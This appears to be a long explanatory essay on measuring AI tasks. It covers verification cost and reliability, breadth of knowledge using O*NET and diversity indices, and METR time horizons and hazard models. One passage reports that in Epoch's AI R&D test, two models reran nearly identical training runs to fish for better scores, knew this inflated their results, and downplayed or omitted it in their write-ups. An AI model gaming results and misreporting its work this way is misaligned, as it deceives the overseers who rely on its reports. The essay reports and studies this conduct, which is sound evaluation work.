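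The time a check takes can also change as the work succeeds. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants look for the fastest way to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight GPUs. Checking an entry means running the training. In mid-2024 a run took 45 minutes, so one machine could do 32 runs a day. Entrants have since cut that time to just under three minutes, which allows about 480 runs a day.

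Some answers that nobody can judge today, such as forecasts, become easier to judge later. Six months after someone writes a strategy memo, it's usually clear whether some of its predictions were right. Research taste, the ability to pick questions worth pursuing, may take much longer to judge. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer review often can't establish how much a research idea will matter, and that only time and the idea's effects in the world can. People who can't wait that long use quicker substitutes, such as reviewers' opinions. These substitutes probably have higher error rates, and people can't find out how much higher until the slow results come in.

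### Expensive checks and unclear ones

Tasks that are hard to check can have very little else in common. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets aside subjective tasks, such as writing a beautiful poem, and sorts the rest by how much work checking takes compared with solving. Code and mathematical proofs take less work to check than to produce. Checking a translation takes nearly as much work as producing it, since anyone who wants to be sure of it more or less has to translate the passage again. Checking figures pulled from a million irregular PDF files, one from each, also takes nearly as much work as extracting them, because the checker has to open each file and find the table. The essay calls it circular to have a second model check such work. If checking is as hard as solving, there is little reason to trust the checker more than the solver.

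A second model can still help check the first one's work if the two make different mistakes. A user may also not need every figure checked. At a minute per file, checking a million files takes about 16,700 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 takes less than seven hours and gives the error rate to within about five percentage points. That is enough for someone who wants an average from the data, but it doesn't tell a user whether a particular figure is correct.

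Subjective tasks can be cheap to check. *LLM verification* (2025) counts verification as cheap where human judgement is the standard and as expensive where the answer depends on facts about the world. On this view, a joke is cheaper to check than a claim about diet, because a few readers can tell whether it is funny. The readers may disagree, though, and the resulting errors can be a serious problem even when each verdict costs almost nothing.

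An unclear goal is worse, because spending more on checking doesn't fix it. If a client wants a "better" report but can't explain what would make it better, hiring ten more reviewers adds opinions without settling whether the report is better. The error rates also lose their meaning, since a false acceptance means accepting a wrong answer, and an unclear goal doesn't define which answers are wrong.

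An expensive check can still be accurate: a million-dollar experiment may have a tiny error rate. A developer with enough money can run it and train a model on the results, or look for a cheaper test that gives the same results. So AI will probably learn tasks with expensive checks well before tasks with unclear goals, and a forecast that groups both as "hard to check" will be too pessimistic about the first or too optimistic about the second.

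### A budget for grading

A 2026 essay, *Benchmarking Real Work*, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has met it. Few fuzzy tasks get into benchmarks because grading them takes so much human effort. As a guideline, the essay suggests that all the grading of a task, over its lifetime, should cost roughly as much as having a skilled person do the task once. If one grade costs 5% of that, the budget covers about 20 grades. At that rate, each grade can take two hours for a job that took an engineer 40 hours.

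The essay proposes getting the cost this low by collecting tasks from engineers' ordinary work. Before starting a job, the engineer saves the project's state and a rough note of their plan. Afterwards, a model expands the note into full instructions and drafts conditions for an automatic judge, with some human checking that they are sensible. An agent then attempts the same job from the saved starting point. The engineer, who has just solved the problem, only has to decide whether the agent's version could replace their own. Grading is quick for clear failures and slowest for borderline cases.

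Twenty grades are too few to measure an agent's success rate precisely. If an agent passes ten of 20 attempts, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Comparing four models would leave only five attempts for each. Engineers may also tend to mark down a solution because it isn't the one they chose.

The 5% figure is perhaps more useful for deciding what to delegate. If answers cost almost nothing to produce, each right answer that passes the check costs $V/(pa)$. With $V$ at 5% of the human cost, this is cheaper than doing the job by hand whenever $pa$ is above 0.05. An agent that succeeds one time in ten, with 95% of its right answers passing, would deliver right answers at about 53% of the human cost. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrong answers do when they pass the check.

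### A clear score with costly trials

Research on training AI models often has a clear score but is expensive to check. The length of a training run is an unambiguous measure, for example, but METR (2026) spent more than $10,000 on preliminary runs in which agents tried to improve NanoGPT training.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test run by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

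Such a budget can run out quickly. If one training run took 100 GPU-hours, for example, the budget would cover 30 runs, enough to test ten ideas with three runs each to average out random variation.

Neither model came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods Sol had access to. But it also slowed training a lot, and at similar training times the part Epoch counted as legitimate achieved 15%. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Even with a clear score, someone had to decide whether to compare methods after equal amounts of training or time, and that decision affected the result.

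Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a check in one run, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on how many attempts the generator makes and whether it reports them all. A verifier can guard against this by running the final method again, but that takes more GPU time. Epoch's researchers ended up checking each result themselves, so the cost of a check also included their labour.

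The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither fully solved the task. Astra scored highest, with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Since SDPO is known to work, this was in effect a false rejection, but the experiments don't show whether the cause was an unlucky run or a faulty implementation. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. The test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how often models would succeed at others.

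When research has no clear score, qualified graders may be harder to find than computing power. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Few people are better qualified to grade such work, but this check is available only for questions that someone has recently answered and not yet published.

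### A cheap check of the wrong thing

Automatic software tests are cheap, fast and repeatable, but the SWE-bench reviews showed that their standard can differ from that of a project's maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measures the difference on 18 requested changes to two large open-source projects. These changes had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted each change without seeing the tests and passed all of them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged unchanged. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of fault.

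| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working core function but with little else. Only four submissions passed, so the percentages in the last column are very rough. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and style, and METR put little effort into optimizing the agent's performance.

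The submissions still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. The formula for the price of an accepted answer assumes that users throw rejected answers away, so it overstates the cost of work that can be repaired like this.

In METR's 2026 follow-up, the projects' own maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. To check for the opposite error, they also reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change on only one of those issues. The false rejection rate is a share of the acceptable changes, not of the rejected ones, so the 1 in 27 allows only a rough estimate of it. Suppose the tests pass 60 changes in 100, and maintainers would accept 30 of these plus one or two of the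 40 that fail. Then the tests pass about 95% of the acceptable changes and about 44% of the unacceptable ones. The 95% is uncertain because METR didn't pick the 31 changes at random, but the 44% would barely move if the tests had wrongly rejected several more.

A false acceptance rate that high distorts other measurements. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the test results, but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. METR is confident that the tests overstate the length of task a model can handle, but is much less sure whether models are also improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

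The maintainers rejected some human-written changes that had already been merged, which shows that their verdicts were noisy. But on average they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

The models in both comparisons are old by now, but newer ones still fall short in at least one workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the demanding standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two lead its index of AI capabilities.

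Part of the gap between tests and reviewers takes little effort to close, because a program can check formatting as easily as it runs tests. Someone has to read the work to judge its documentation and readability, and METR treats it as an open question how well a language model can do this instead.

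## How can the number of fields a task draws on be counted?

The simplest way to measure breadth is to list fields and count the ones a task needs. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, already lists 33 areas of knowledge, including biology, telecommunications, and law and government. O*NET rates whole occupations rather than single tasks, so its ratings only approximate a task's breadth, but they are public and cover most kinds of work.

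### Counting from a list

O*NET's questionnaire asks how important each area is to the work, from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"). It also asks what level of knowledge the work needs, on a scale that runs up to 7 and has example activities as guides. For biology, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appendix G OE Knowledge Questionnaire Sept 2021* puts feeding domestic animals near the bottom of this scale, studying the effects of pollution on marine life in the middle, and identifying a new virus near the top.

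The level scale uses different examples for each area, so a 5 in biology and a 5 in law may not represent the same amount of knowledge. The importance scale uses the same wording for every area, which makes it a safer basis for counting fields, but it doesn't capture depth. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the example of speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but the level is 70 out of 100 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals.

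Most of the knowledge ratings come from people who do the work. O*NET samples workplaces and then workers within them. It aims for 20 completed questionnaires per occupation and may stop sampling once it is sure of getting 15. Where workers are hard to reach, it recruits experts with at least five years' experience in the occupation, and it has relied on them more as response rates have fallen. It then averages the answers and converts the averages to a scale from 0 to 100, so an average of 3 ("important") becomes 50.

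The table counts the knowledge areas that score at or above each of four thresholds in O*NET's *Biochemists and Biophysicists* and *Information Security Analysts*. The last two columns count broader fields, using the ten headings that group the 33 areas in O*NET's *Browse by Knowledge*.

| Lowest importance counted | Biochemists, areas | Security analysts, areas | Biochemists, headings | Security analysts, headings |
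|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 25 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 8 |

Biochemistry looks more than twice as broad as information security at a threshold of 75, equally broad at 50, and narrower at 40. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 48 would put biochemistry ahead by ten areas to eight, because management scores 49 for biochemists and medicine 48. If 20 people rate an area and their answers typically differ by about one point on the five-point scale, the average has a standard error of nearly 6 points out of 100, so a gap of one or two points is mostly noise. The O*NET database includes a standard error for each rating (*Appendix 2. Item Rating Level Statistics*), so anyone who counts areas can check how many are borderline.

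The count depends as much on how areas are grouped as on the threshold. At a threshold of 50, biochemists and analysts each have eight areas, but four of the biochemists' areas (biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics) fall under the single heading "Mathematics and Science", while the analysts' eight are spread over six headings. Neither the list of areas nor the list of headings is the correct one, and a finer list that split biology into ecology, genetics and virology would change the counts again, probably by more for biochemists.

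Some areas are so common that they barely distinguish one kind of work from another. O*NET's *Mathematicians* lists four areas of knowledge, and its *Emergency Management Directors* lists 13. English, computing, and education and training are on both lists, and all three also score above 50 for biochemists and security analysts. Without them, mathematicians are left with one area and emergency managers with ten. If the count is meant to show how narrow an AI system could be, it makes sense to leave out at least English, since any language model can already use it.

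### Weighing shares and distances

A count gives a field that supplies a tenth of the knowledge the same weight as one that supplies most of it. If $p_i$ is the share that comes from field $i$, and the shares add up to 1, the effective number of fields is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of fields is the number of equally used fields that would have the same entropy, a measure of spread (the sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign). Suppose a task draws 70% on biology, 20% on chemistry and 10% on law. The entropy is 0.80, and the effective number is about 2.2. Three equal shares would give 3, and a task wholly within one field would give 1.

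The effective number ignores the fact that biology is closer to chemistry than to law. A measure called Rao–Stirling diversity takes this into account. As *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) recounts, Rao first proposed it in mathematical biology, and Stirling suggested it in 2007 as a general measure for science and technology. Its formula is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

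where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between fields $i$ and $j$, from 0 for identical fields to 1 for the most distant. Say biology and chemistry are 0.2 apart, biology and law 0.9, and chemistry and law 0.8. Then

$$\Delta = 2\,(0.7 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.2 + 0.7 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.8) = 0.214$$

The 2 is there because the sum runs over ordered pairs, so biology–law and law–biology both count. Counting each pair once gives 0.107 for the same task, so anyone reporting a value needs to say which way they counted. The 0.214 is the average distance between the fields of two pieces of the task's knowledge picked at random. Law supplies only a tenth of the knowledge, but pairs that include law account for about three quarters of the total.

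Including distance also makes the score less sensitive to how finely we divide the fields. Suppose we split biology into two halves that are 0.05 apart and equally far from every other field. The plain count rises from 3 to 4 and the effective number from 2.2 to 3.6, although the task hasn't changed. Rao–Stirling diversity rises only from 0.214 to 0.226.

Stirling divided diversity into variety (how many fields there are), balance (how evenly the task uses them) and disparity (how different they are). *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) agrees that all three are necessary and that none is sufficient alone. But *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the Rao–Stirling formula has only two factors, distances and products of shares, and so can't separate variety from balance. For example, with every distance set to 1, a task split evenly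 between two fields scores 0.5, and so does a task split less evenly among three, in shares of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth.

A more general version raises the distances to a power $\alpha$ and the products of shares to a power $\beta$. With both powers at 0, it counts pairs of different fields, and with both at 1, it is Rao–Stirling diversity. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2009) points out that choosing a formula requires first judging which aspect of diversity matters. For Tool AI, disparity probably matters most, because a system that knows two neighbouring fields is hardly more general than a system that knows one. But no diversity index would show *which* fields a task needs. A system that knows biology and chemistry raises different worries from one that knows psychology and computer security, even if the fields in each pair are equally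 far apart.

All of these measures need each field's share, which is easier to get for a research paper than for a task. Researchers usually calculate a paper's shares from its references, so if a fifth of the cited articles are in chemistry journals, chemistry's share is 0.2. For a task, we could use hours worked, steps taken or documents consulted, but each might give a different answer. O*NET's importance scores are a poor substitute. Dividing each score by the occupation's total gives an effective number of about 25 areas for biochemists and 23 for security analysts, out of a possible 33, because the many minor areas add up.

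### Do the indices agree?

Most of the evidence on how well these indices work comes from studies of interdisciplinary research, and it isn't encouraging. *Indicators of the Interdisciplinarity of Journals* (2010) computed Rao–Stirling diversity in four ways for 8,207 journals. It used two definitions of distance and applied each to the journals that a given journal cites and, separately, to the journals that cite it. The rankings from one version had correlations of only about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.30 with the other three. At one position, the four top-20 lists have a general medical journal, a zoology bulletin, a review of medical devices and a physics journal.

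Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since a journal can draw on many fields and still have readers in only one. But the study also found that the result depends heavily on how distance is defined, a technical choice that few users of a score would think to ask about. *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures* (Wang and Schneider, 2018) found that measures can disagree even when they are meant to capture the same aspect of interdisciplinarity. Digital Science's *Interdisciplinary Research* compared indicators for a common set of disciplines and countries, and concluded that the choice of data, method and indicator can produce "seriously inconsistent results".

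Agreement with experts is only a little better established. *Are bibliometric measures consistent with scientists' perceptions?* (2021) found mild correlations between common citation-based measures and scientists' own assessments of their work at a Japanese institute devoted to interdisciplinary research. It's hard to tell whether the mismatch comes from the measures or the assessments. The scientists may not share a definition of interdisciplinarity, and a reference list is an indirect record of what someone knew when they did the work. People also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with needing the knowledge in them.

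These studies concern journals and papers, so they don't show how an index would perform on tasks. I expect it to do no better there, because tasks don't even have reference lists. A breadth score is probably still useful for comparing tasks scored in exactly the same way. *Interactive Overlays of Journals and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) similarly limits valid comparisons, whether between groups of papers or over time, to those that use the same underlying map of journals. It also warns against using such measures without specifying the unit of analysis, which matters a great deal for AI.

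### One broad task or many narrow ones

An occupation can be broad because each of its tasks is broad, or because it includes many narrow tasks that have little in common. The effective number can separate the two. Ecologists, who have the same problem with species in different habitats, use a formula that for equally weighted tasks is

$$N_{\text{whole job}} = N_{\text{within}} \times N_{\text{across}}$$

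We calculate $N_{\text{whole job}}$ by averaging the tasks' shares and computing the effective number from the result. We calculate $N_{\text{within}}$ by computing the entropy of each task separately, averaging those entropies and taking the exponential. $N_{\text{across}}$ is $N_{\text{whole job}}$ divided by $N_{\text{within}}$, and it can be read as the number of tasks that have no fields in common. All the jobs in this table are equally broad when measured by $N_{\text{whole job}}$.

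| Job | Within a task | Across tasks | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, each in a different field | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two tasks, each split evenly between two fields, with no field in common | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One task split evenly among four fields | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A developer could give the job in the top row to four narrow systems that never exchange anything. The job in the bottom row needs one system that knows all four fields, or several narrow systems and somebody who can combine their work. Whether Tool AI can do a task therefore depends on the breadth within that task. Even this breadth can mislead, because a task may use several fields without mixing them much. *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* accounts for mixing by pairing diversity with a measure of how closely the sources in a body of research are connected.

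O*NET rates whole jobs, so its ratings can include fields that a particular task doesn't need. Education and training scores 68 for biochemists, most likely because teaching and supervising students is one of their core tasks. Determining the structure of a protein is also a core task, but it needs no knowledge of teaching. O*NET publishes editable versions of its questionnaires, so a researcher could ask people who have done a task, or a language model, the same questions about that task alone. As far as I can tell, though, no large set of such task-level ratings exists.

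### The route matters

Protein structures also illustrate the main difficulty with measuring breadth. For decades, people determined a protein's three-dimensional shape by experiment. A laboratory might purify the protein, grow crystals, scatter X-rays off them and work back from the pattern to the positions of the atoms. This takes biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and some engineering. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments do. Its main inputs are the protein's sequence of building blocks and similar sequences from other organisms, and it can only predict structures. Scoring the task by what biochemists know would have wrongly suggested that it needed a fairly broad system.

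Breadth is therefore a property of a route to the solution. To get a property of the task, we can take the narrowest route that meets the standard:

$$B(\text{task}) = \min_{r\ \text{meets the standard}} B(r)$$

Breadth, like required autonomy, is a minimum, so a score based on how people work gives only an upper limit on $B(\text{task})$. The limit falls whenever somebody finds a way to do the task with fewer fields, but proving that no such way exists is much harder. A general language model may also use ideas from a dozen fields when a specialist would use one, so its behaviour can make a task look broader than it is.

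How narrow a task AlphaFold performs depends on how much of the project is counted and what counts as success. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had found by methods that draw on many fields, so scoring the whole project, including the training data, gives a much higher figure than scoring only the use of the finished system. A prediction may be good enough to guide the next experiment, but if the structure must be confirmed in the laboratory, the task still needs the laboratory's knowledge.

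Sometimes a task's result has to meet standards from several fields, and then a cleverer method can't remove the need for knowledge of those fields. A plan for responding to an epidemic has to be medically sound, legal and acceptable to the public. However the planner works, someone has to know enough law to tell whether the plan is legal. If a human lawyer reviews the plans, the system that writes them could draw on fewer fields, but more plans would be rejected and checking them would take more work.

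### Taking a field away

Asking people which fields they used depends on their memory and their judgement. A more direct test is to remove access to one field and measure how much worse the work gets. If a system succeeds at a task with probability $P$, and with probability $P_{-k}$ after losing field $k$, the loss is

$$L_k = P - P_{-k}$$

The breadth of the system's route is then the number of fields for which $L_k$ exceeds some threshold. If no loss is negative, we could also divide each loss by the total to get shares for calculating the effective number.

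Researchers could remove chemistry from a team of people by leaving out the chemist. With an AI model, they could withhold chemistry documents and tools, which is cheap but leaves whatever the model learned in training. They could also train the model further to remove its knowledge of chemistry, though this may only suppress the knowledge. The cleanest method is to train a new model without any chemistry texts. This is very expensive for a large model, and texts about cooking, news and history will still contain some chemistry.

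These methods can all mislead when one field can substitute for another. A system might succeed at a task 80% of the time with both statistics and physics, 78% with only one of them and 20% with neither. Removing either field alone lowers the success rate by only 2 points, so the task appears to need neither. To find the narrowest route, researchers would have to look for the smallest *set* of fields that is enough to meet the standard. O*NET's 33 areas form 528 pairs, 5,456 triples and about 8.6 billion sets in all, so researchers could test only a small selection.

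Basic fields cause the opposite error, an overcount. A model without mathematics would do worse at physics, economics and engineering, so a large drop in performance on a task doesn't show that the task uses mathematics directly. Comparing that drop with the drops on unrelated tasks would help to separate a specific need for mathematics from general damage to the model.

The test also takes many attempts. At a success rate near 80%, detecting a loss of 5 points with reasonable confidence requires roughly 500 attempts with the field and 500 without it. Covering all 33 areas one at a time would take about 17,000 attempts, all of which need checking. That is feasible for programming problems with automatic tests, but not for research proposals that an expert must read.

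No published study appears to have scored the breadth of tasks by removing fields of knowledge from a model. In the closest work, researchers filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data, or train the model to forget it, and then check that the model does worse on questions related to weapons but keeps its other abilities. These experiments show that part of a field can be removed, but the researchers choose test questions to match the knowledge they removed. Measuring breadth would require keeping the task fixed and removing one field after another.

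## Does the length of a task show how much autonomy it needs?

Rating work by its length is an old idea. In the 1950s Elliott Jaques, a consultant to a British maker of metal parts, wanted a fair way to settle the firm's recurring disputes over pay. He divided each job into what the manager prescribes, such as quantity, quality, deadline and resources, and what the worker decides. He rated the job by its "time-span of discretion", how long its holder can work before poor judgement would show. The span might be a day for a machine operator whose parts go to an inspector every evening, and several years for an executive in charge of a new product line.

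Anyone choosing between Tool AI and a more independent system wants to know how long the work has to go on without correction. Jaques's measure is similar, but it depends on the manager as well as the work. A manager who starts reviewing drafts weekly instead of quarterly shortens the span without changing the job. To describe the job itself, we would need the shortest span any manager could arrange, and check latency limits how short that can be. If a bad decision takes two years to show its effects, weekly meetings may not reveal it.

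### Four kinds of length

Researchers measure the length of an agent's work in at least four ways: the time a skilled human would need, the number of actions the agent takes (often called tool calls), how long it runs, and its longest stretch without human input. One of METR's test tasks, which takes a skilled human 56 minutes, is to work out rules from examples and write a script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. If an agent does this in eight minutes with 30 actions, and stops once after five minutes to ask a question, its longest stretch without human input is five minutes.

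| Measure | In this example | What can change it while the task stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-human time | 56 minutes | Timing people who know the project better |
| Actions | 30 | A model that writes the script in one attempt |
| Running time | 8 minutes | Faster chips |
| Longest stretch without human input | 5 minutes | A user who approves every command |

None of these numbers is the task's required autonomy, since the user could perhaps have approved every command and still got a good script.

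Skilled-human time is the most stable of the four, but it depends on who does the work. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Running time is much less stable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

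Adding up human time can also mislead. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on length, and people often take it to be the time an agent can work alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds, and the longest would take around 30 hours. A program scores every task.

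Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length. An agent then attempts each task several times without human help, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

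$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so $\beta$ is roughly 1. On a task that takes a human two hours, the formula gives a success rate of $1/(1 + 120/59)$, or 33%.

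The 59 minutes measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human, and the model itself may have run for much less time. The model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance at every one-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

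All of METR's agents work alone, so a success doesn't show that the task needed that much independence.

### How far the horizon moves

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half from 8.5 minutes. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress appear faster, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, and METR attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

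The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon, especially for models near the limit of the task set. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, then recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though this record was strictly better than the real one, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer.

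Excluding tasks with public text cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that four in five individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise could lower the model's horizon by 25% to 40%. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, which often means the horizon could be off by a factor of two in either direction. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November it had harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

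Equal ratios of human time may not represent equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's line did, and the improvement was greatest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

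### Compounding errors

A common explanation of why agents fail at long tasks is that errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever happened before. It finishes with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that probability rises to about 90%, and the length of task it has an even chance of finishing rises from 69 steps to 693.

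The assumption that every mistake is fatal matters a lot. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. Human checks can also make up for unreliability. Suppose a person checks the work after every 25 steps and the agent redoes any stretch that contains a mistake. If the checks are perfect, finishing a 100-step task takes about 129 steps on average. With a single check at the end, it would take about 273, because any mistake would mean redoing the whole task. So an agent that fails when it works alone may do well with three extra checks.

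Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. His model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute a human would need, the agent runs the same risk of failing, however far it has already got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70. The two formulas compare as follows for a horizon of 59 minutes.

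| Human time | METR's curve ($\beta = 1$) | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

Ord judged that his one-parameter curve fitted about as well overall as METR's two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans' success rate fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts, perhaps because humans recover better. But the human data also mixed people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern.

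In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the data with a Weibull curve, a generalisation of Ord's:

$$p = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. With $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The value of $k$ makes a big difference when users need high reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes under a constant hazard, but only about half a minute with $k = 0.6$. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord regards horizons at that level as deeply uncertain.

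A falling hazard across a set of tasks doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, because a mixture of tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose the hazard within each task is constant, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. Average success is then 58% at one hour and 45% at two. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 58% success at one hour would mean 34% at two (58% squared). Average success falls more slowly in the mixture because agents have already failed most of the hard tasks by the first hour.

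Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's or Hamilton's can't rule out a rising hazard, however much data goes into them. Running the same task several times gives more information. At a task length where the agent succeeds half the time, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time if each run were a coin toss, but half the time if the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest. The data lean towards the second pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. This would have happened in about 60% of sets if the runs had been independent, with success rates taken from the fitted curve.

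Using such repeats, Zhao found no evidence that hazards fall within a task. Hazards seemed to rise for the five strongest models in METR's original data, but in the revised data that result disappears if the analysis keeps only tasks with measured human times. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't test, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

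The time a task takes a human may not even track the number of steps it needs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the constant-risk model to Project Euler's math-based programming problems, and warns that these often reward one correct insight rather than a long, error-free derivation. A mathematician might spend five hours looking for an insight that takes one line to write down. METR's measure would count that as a long task, but a model that answers a single question and then stops could do it.

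### How much freedom users grant

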